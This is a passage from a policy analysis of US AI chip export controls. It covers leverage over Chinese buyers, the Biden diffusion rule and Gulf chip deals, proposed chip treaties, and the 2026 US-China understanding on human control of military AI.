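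Baker's proposal concerns training on large numbers of specialised chips. Private checks suit rules about size because the answer can be yes or no. To apply them to military use, the two sides would first have to agree on a program to identify military data. It might recognise a photograph of a tank but not an army's disguised delivery schedule.

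## What keeps the recipient in the bargain

An inspector's proof that a recipient has used permitted chips for military work is useful only if the supplier can then penalize the recipient. In most cases the only available penalty is to stop future supplies. Whether that threat restrains the recipient depends on how much it needs those supplies and on whether the supplier would stop them.

### How quickly a cut-off hurts

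Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese cloud company owns 100,000 H200s and plans to buy 50,000 more every year. If the United States stops the sales, the company keeps the chips it has, but it will have a third fewer than planned after one year and 60% fewer after three. If it can replace half of the missing chips with equally good Chinese ones, the shortfall falls to 17% after one year and 30% after three.

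A company that rents all its chips would lose access to them on the day its lease ended. A ban on renting can therefore work at once, unlike a ban on sales, which works slowly because buyers keep the chips they already own. In both cases the recipient loses only the difference between what it had and the best substitute it can find, so the effect of a ban depends as much on the quality of Chinese chips as on the quality of American ones.

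### Selling chips to keep China dependent

In *The AI Export Dilemma* (2024), Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, described American policy as a contest between three visions. The argument over China now has three main camps. One would sell widely to keep foreign customers on American technology, another would sell little to preserve the American lead, and the third would sell in return for conditions.

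In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack". Part of that dependence comes from CUDA, the software programmers use to run their work on Nvidia's chips. A program tuned for CUDA needs rewriting and testing before it runs well on a Chinese chip, and a large company has thousands of such programs. When Alibaba buys an H200, a Chinese chipmaker may also lose an order, the revenue from it and the customer's help in finding faults.

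Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shares Lutnick's view that the United States should sell chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In November 2026, President Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own.

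Trump's remark raises a problem for his commerce secretary. If a ban would drive China to make its own chips, the United States would weaken its own leverage by imposing one. The threat of a ban could still work if Chinese leaders expected the transition to take many years and do them a lot of harm in the meantime.

### Selling chips as help to a rival

Opponents of the sales, such as Matt Pottinger, expect China to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does. Chinese factories cannot yet make enough good AI chips to meet demand, so the opponents argue that imported H200s add to China's computing power without displacing sales of Chinese chips. On this view, the sales would help China while it is short of computing power, and the United States would lose its leverage before it wanted to use it.

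Beijing's treatment of its own companies supports this view. The government has turned away some chips they want, accepting a disadvantage now to become less dependent later. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. That September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told the largest technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In January 2026 Reuters reported that customs officials had told import agents that H200s were not permitted, though Nvidia's H200 sales later in the year show that Beijing let some in.

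Bessent has described the same pattern from the American side. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he saw "a paucity of orders" for H200s as China tried to build its own chips, which he thought were "probably many years behind". But Nvidia and AMD applied for licences to send China 3.4 million chips, so Chinese companies seem to have wanted far more than their government let them have.

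Public estimates of China's AI chip output are uncertain and soon out of date. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export control bureau, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis rates that chip at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 79% of an H200's speed. If Huawei met its target, the year's output would match about 470,000 H200s in raw speed. The nearly 880,000 chips that US officials approved for China would provide almost twice as much if they were all H200s.

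Chinese chips may not improve steadily either. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its next chip, the 950PR, would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of 8,000, about half the H200's and well below the 910C's. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a critic of chip sales to China, estimated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His figures are forecasts, but they show how China could make more chips every year and still fall further behind.

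### What Alibaba and Tencent expect in 2027 and 2028

The November 2026 rule on rented chips made Chinese companies consider whether to stay in the bargain, and two of the largest gave their answers on earnings calls that week.

Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, reports that James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said the company's cloud business mainly ran existing models and could do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Martin Lau, Tencent's president, warned that its next Hunyuan model would need more time to train, and said the rule "sets everyone back in China". He also expected American controls to speed up the Chinese chip industry.

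Alibaba was more confident about training. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that chips from its subsidiary T-Head could already support the training of very large models. *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips*, in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Alibaba is using them for its next Qwen model. Wu expected T-Head's production to grow substantially in 2027 or 2028. But he said that computing power in China might be scarcest in those two years, according to *阿里巴巴業績會*, a report on Alibaba's earnings call by the Hong Kong outlet HK01. Alibaba might reduce its 20-gigawatt target for data-centre capacity.

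Wu was speaking to investors, and Ganglani notes that Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so Wu had good reason to praise T-Head's chips. His admission of a shortage is more credible because it did not help him. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA for *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* that Chinese AI companies still depended heavily on the best Nvidia chips. CNA also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

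China's dependence therefore seems real but temporary, and concentrated in the training of large new models. This is a problem for a supplier worried about military use, because an army that fine-tunes an existing model or uses one to summarise intercepted messages needs only a modest number of chips, which Chinese factories can already supply. A cut-off would do most harm to commercial projects, such as the training of Tencent's next model.

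### Whether anyone believes the threat

Stopping the next shipment would also cost the supplier money. Nvidia would lose billions of dollars in sales, and the US government would lose its share of the revenue.

China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in many magnets and electronic parts. When the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025, Lutnick linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets. Because Washington was trading chip sales for minerals, it could hardly use the same sales to demand restraint from the Chinese army. The Reuters report *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) describes rare-earth shipments as still far below their earlier level and notes that Beijing has vowed to retaliate against the latest American restrictions.

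The United States nevertheless showed in November 2026 that it will cut supplies. Huang resigned from Nvidia over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese spy, an allegation Beijing rejects. Within days the Commerce Department restricted rented computing power, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China. Huang was back as chief executive on 23 November after Trump intervened, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

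Deterrence also needs a promise that customers who behave will keep their access. Let m be the chance that the supplier cuts off a customer who misuses the chips, and h the chance that it cuts off an honest one. If L is what the customer would lose and G is what it would gain from misuse, the threat works only if

(m − h) × L > G

As an invented example, suppose a customer who misuses the inputs has a 60% chance of being cut off (m) and an honest customer has a 10% chance (h). Misuse then adds 50 percentage points to the risk of losing access. If scandals and trade disputes raise h to 50% while m stays the same, misuse adds only 10 points. The threat is then a fifth as strong, even though the supplier has become quicker to cut customers off.

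Nvidia stopped shipping to the licensed Chinese buyers without any official claiming that they had broken their conditions. A buyer could reasonably conclude that its own conduct made little difference. Iran had a similar complaint when the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018.

### The diffusion rule's offer to other countries

Most countries have no chip industry like China's, so American suppliers have more influence over them than over China. In its diffusion rule of January 2025, the Biden administration tried to turn that influence into a general bargain that divided countries into three groups.

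| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closest partners | The United States and 18 others, including Japan and Germany | No fixed limit for companies based there |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s or the equivalent per country until 2027, with ways to get more |
| Embargoed group | China, Russia, Iran and others | Presumption of denial |

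A buyer in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without drawing on its country's allowance. A company that met American standards for guarding its buildings, networks and model weights could buy up to 320,000 over two years. A government that aligned its export controls with Washington's could double the country's allowance to 100,000.

The rule also kept most of the computing power in the United States and its partner countries. Companies from the top group could get general permission to build data centres elsewhere if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-group countries and placed no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

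Recipients would have gained a predictable supply in exchange for accepting security measures and an upper limit on that supply. The terms were mainly meant to stop chips and models from reaching China and to keep the largest AI projects in friendly countries. They did little to separate civilian from military work inside a recipient country such as India.

The offer was never tested, because on 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It argued that the requirements would stifle American innovation and that giving dozens of countries second-class status insulted them. Nvidia had also lobbied against the rule. The complaint about status was fair, since Switzerland and Israel were in the middle group, but any scheme that rewards closer partners will rank some countries below others.

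### What the Gulf states received

Trump was touring the Gulf that week, and individual deals replaced the tiers. Before 2025 the United States had blocked most large chip sales to the region for fear that they would be passed on to China, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026).

| Country | What US officials allowed | Main terms | Position in late 2026 |
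|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025, then licence-free access for approved companies from July 2026 | The status of G42 and Core42 ends in April 2027 unless they become American or win renewal | A five-gigawatt campus planned, including the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE |
| Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 chips in 2025 | Security and reporting requirements | The state-backed company Humain plans an 84-megawatt project with Nvidia |
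| Qatar | 300,000 chips in November 2026 | Up to 200,000 go to American-owned data centres and the rest to the state company QAI | Approved on 23 November |

These approvals were generous compared with the diffusion rule they replaced. The chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in 2025 were Nvidia's GB300s, which each have a TPP of about 54,000, so 35,000 of them have as much computing power as about 120,000 H100s. That is more than twice the rule's basic allowance for a whole country. QAI's 100,000 chips would also be double the allowance, even if they were no faster than H100s.

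The history of G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is the best evidence that access to chips can change a recipient's behaviour. G42 removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. It had no comparable Chinese source of chips, and it could leave its Chinese partners without weakening the UAE's defences.

The July 2026 rule treats the United Arab Emirates as a trusted partner. Its stated reasons include help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026). The rule also made it easier to export military equipment there. Washington wants to stop the chips from reaching China but shows little interest in denying military AI to the Emirates.

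Leaving the expiry date in place gives American officials some leverage, because G42 loses its status in April 2027 if they do nothing. But they also demand that G42 become an American company, and EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts did not know whether it could do so by incorporating in an American state or would have to sell a majority of its shares. This uncertainty makes it harder for G42 to comply.

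Qatar's terms give the supplier better control over most of the chips. An American company that owns the data centre can end a Qatari customer's access without asking QAI to return anything. The host government could still seize the data centre, but it would then need parts, software and more chips from the companies whose property it had taken.

Recipients also get contradictory signals. On 20 November Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Three days later his Commerce Department approved the Qatari deal, most of which is for American companies' data centres in Qatar. David Bach, president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that American unpredictability was both a risk and an opportunity for the region, since companies would look for more stable places to put their services. Countries with nuclear power stations wanted fuel guarantees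 to protect them from similar unpredictability, but no Gulf state has such a guarantee for chips.

### Two proposals for a formal bargain

Some researchers would replace these separate deals with a treaty or an international agency. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that members commit to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing the benefits, and keeping dangerous systems from outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement backed by an International AI Agency.

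| | Chips for Peace | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Most states that accept the three commitments | States whose AI regulation the agency has certified |
| What recipients get | Advanced chips, cheaper access to models, computing power to run them, training or cash | The right to import advanced chips, and help through the agency |
| What they give up | Unregulated development of the most advanced AI, and sales that help outsiders build it | Secret or unsupervised training of the largest models |
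| Who verifies | National regulators, an international body, other members and intelligence services | National regulators, with the agency monitoring them |
| What follows a breach | Possible expulsion and loss of advanced hardware and software | No further imports of advanced chips |

O'Keefe leaves regulation mostly to national governments, because he thinks few would let an international body regulate their companies directly. The central body would write common standards, and its experts would inspect or test how well members applied them. Members would also review one another, as countries do in the international body that sets rules against money laundering. A government that ignored the findings could be expelled.

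He recognises that a recipient might take the benefits and leave. A state that had received chips and model weights could keep both after being expelled. Reserved time on computers in another country, or hosted access to a model, would be safer to offer, because the supplier could enforce the bargain by withdrawing them. But that would also leave the recipient more exposed to the supplier's changes of mind and make the bargain less attractive.

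Belfield's agreement would develop in stages. Officials would first number and register advanced chips, then track each one from owner to owner and audit a random sample. Later, chips would have built-in controls. In the last stage, the agreement would support the agency's safeguards, so a state would need certified regulation before it could import chips. Inside each country, companies would report large training runs in advance and submit to audits of their data centres.

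Belfield thinks this could work mainly because supply is concentrated. Each product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He estimates that the largest training run of 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, the planned capacity of the campus in Abu Dhabi. Few organisations could hide or afford a run of that size. He accepts that the proposal would be much less persuasive if better algorithms or training across many sites removed the need to concentrate so much computing power.

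O'Keefe wants to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and would leave models without dangerous capabilities to each member's own laws. Belfield concentrates on the few largest models. Neither plan is mainly about ordinary military AI, so a member could probably keep all these promises while its army used a small model to find vehicles in aerial photographs. These limits make both agreements more practical, because inspectors can measure the size of a training run more easily than its purpose. But they also leave out most of the capabilities that chip suppliers say they want to withhold.

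### Suppliers keep what they deny to others

A government that must promise not to use American chips for its army may point out that the American armed forces use the same chips and models. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same asymmetry. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons, although Article VI obliges them to negotiate towards disarmament. India has long called this arrangement discriminatory.

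Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty answer that an unequal rule can still benefit the countries it restricts most. A country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none, and nearly every country has joined the treaty. This argument is less convincing for AI. A country that gives up AI for intelligence or targeting cannot count on its neighbours to do the same, because those neighbours can adapt an open-weight model without anyone's permission.

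O'Keefe also proposes compensation. The states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes in poorer states, which would help decide what those programmes contained. He concedes that some developing countries think the nuclear agency's similar promises fell short. Compensation may persuade a country that wants cheaper medical or farming services, but it is unlikely to satisfy one that fears an attack.

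Suppliers could also accept the rule themselves. The chemical and biological conventions ban the same weapons for every member, so no member has to defend a permanent privilege. An agreement could likewise ban AI help with biological weapons for every member, and the United States and China have both already renounced those weapons. O'Keefe's plan partly follows this approach by making members regulate their own companies first. He admits that governments may be lenient with national champions and even less willing to restrain their own AI projects. The Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic to drop its last two conditions supports his concern.

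An unequal arrangement is easiest to accept for a recipient that already relies on the supplier for protection. The Emirates can accept American military superiority because American forces help to defend them. China is building its forces partly to fight the Americans, so it is unlikely to promise that its army will do without AI in exchange for any number of H200s.

### What the United States and China have agreed

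The two governments have started to discuss AI directly, without making chips part of the deal. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "AI".

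Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen that November, Bessent said the talks should help prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides share good ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump came home and announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

Bessent also reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions in this context. In 2024, Xi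 and President Biden made a narrower commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Neither government has explained how it would monitor the new understanding, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. Nor has either defined a major operation or said how much a human must do, so an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a model's advice might meet the condition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations.

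The understanding would apply equally to both armies and let each build any AI it liked, which may be why the two presidents could agree on it. It also places no obligations on chip buyers. The American restrictions on rented chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Beijing's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. Reuters expected the two men to meet again in Miami in December, before their trade truce was due to run out on 10 January.
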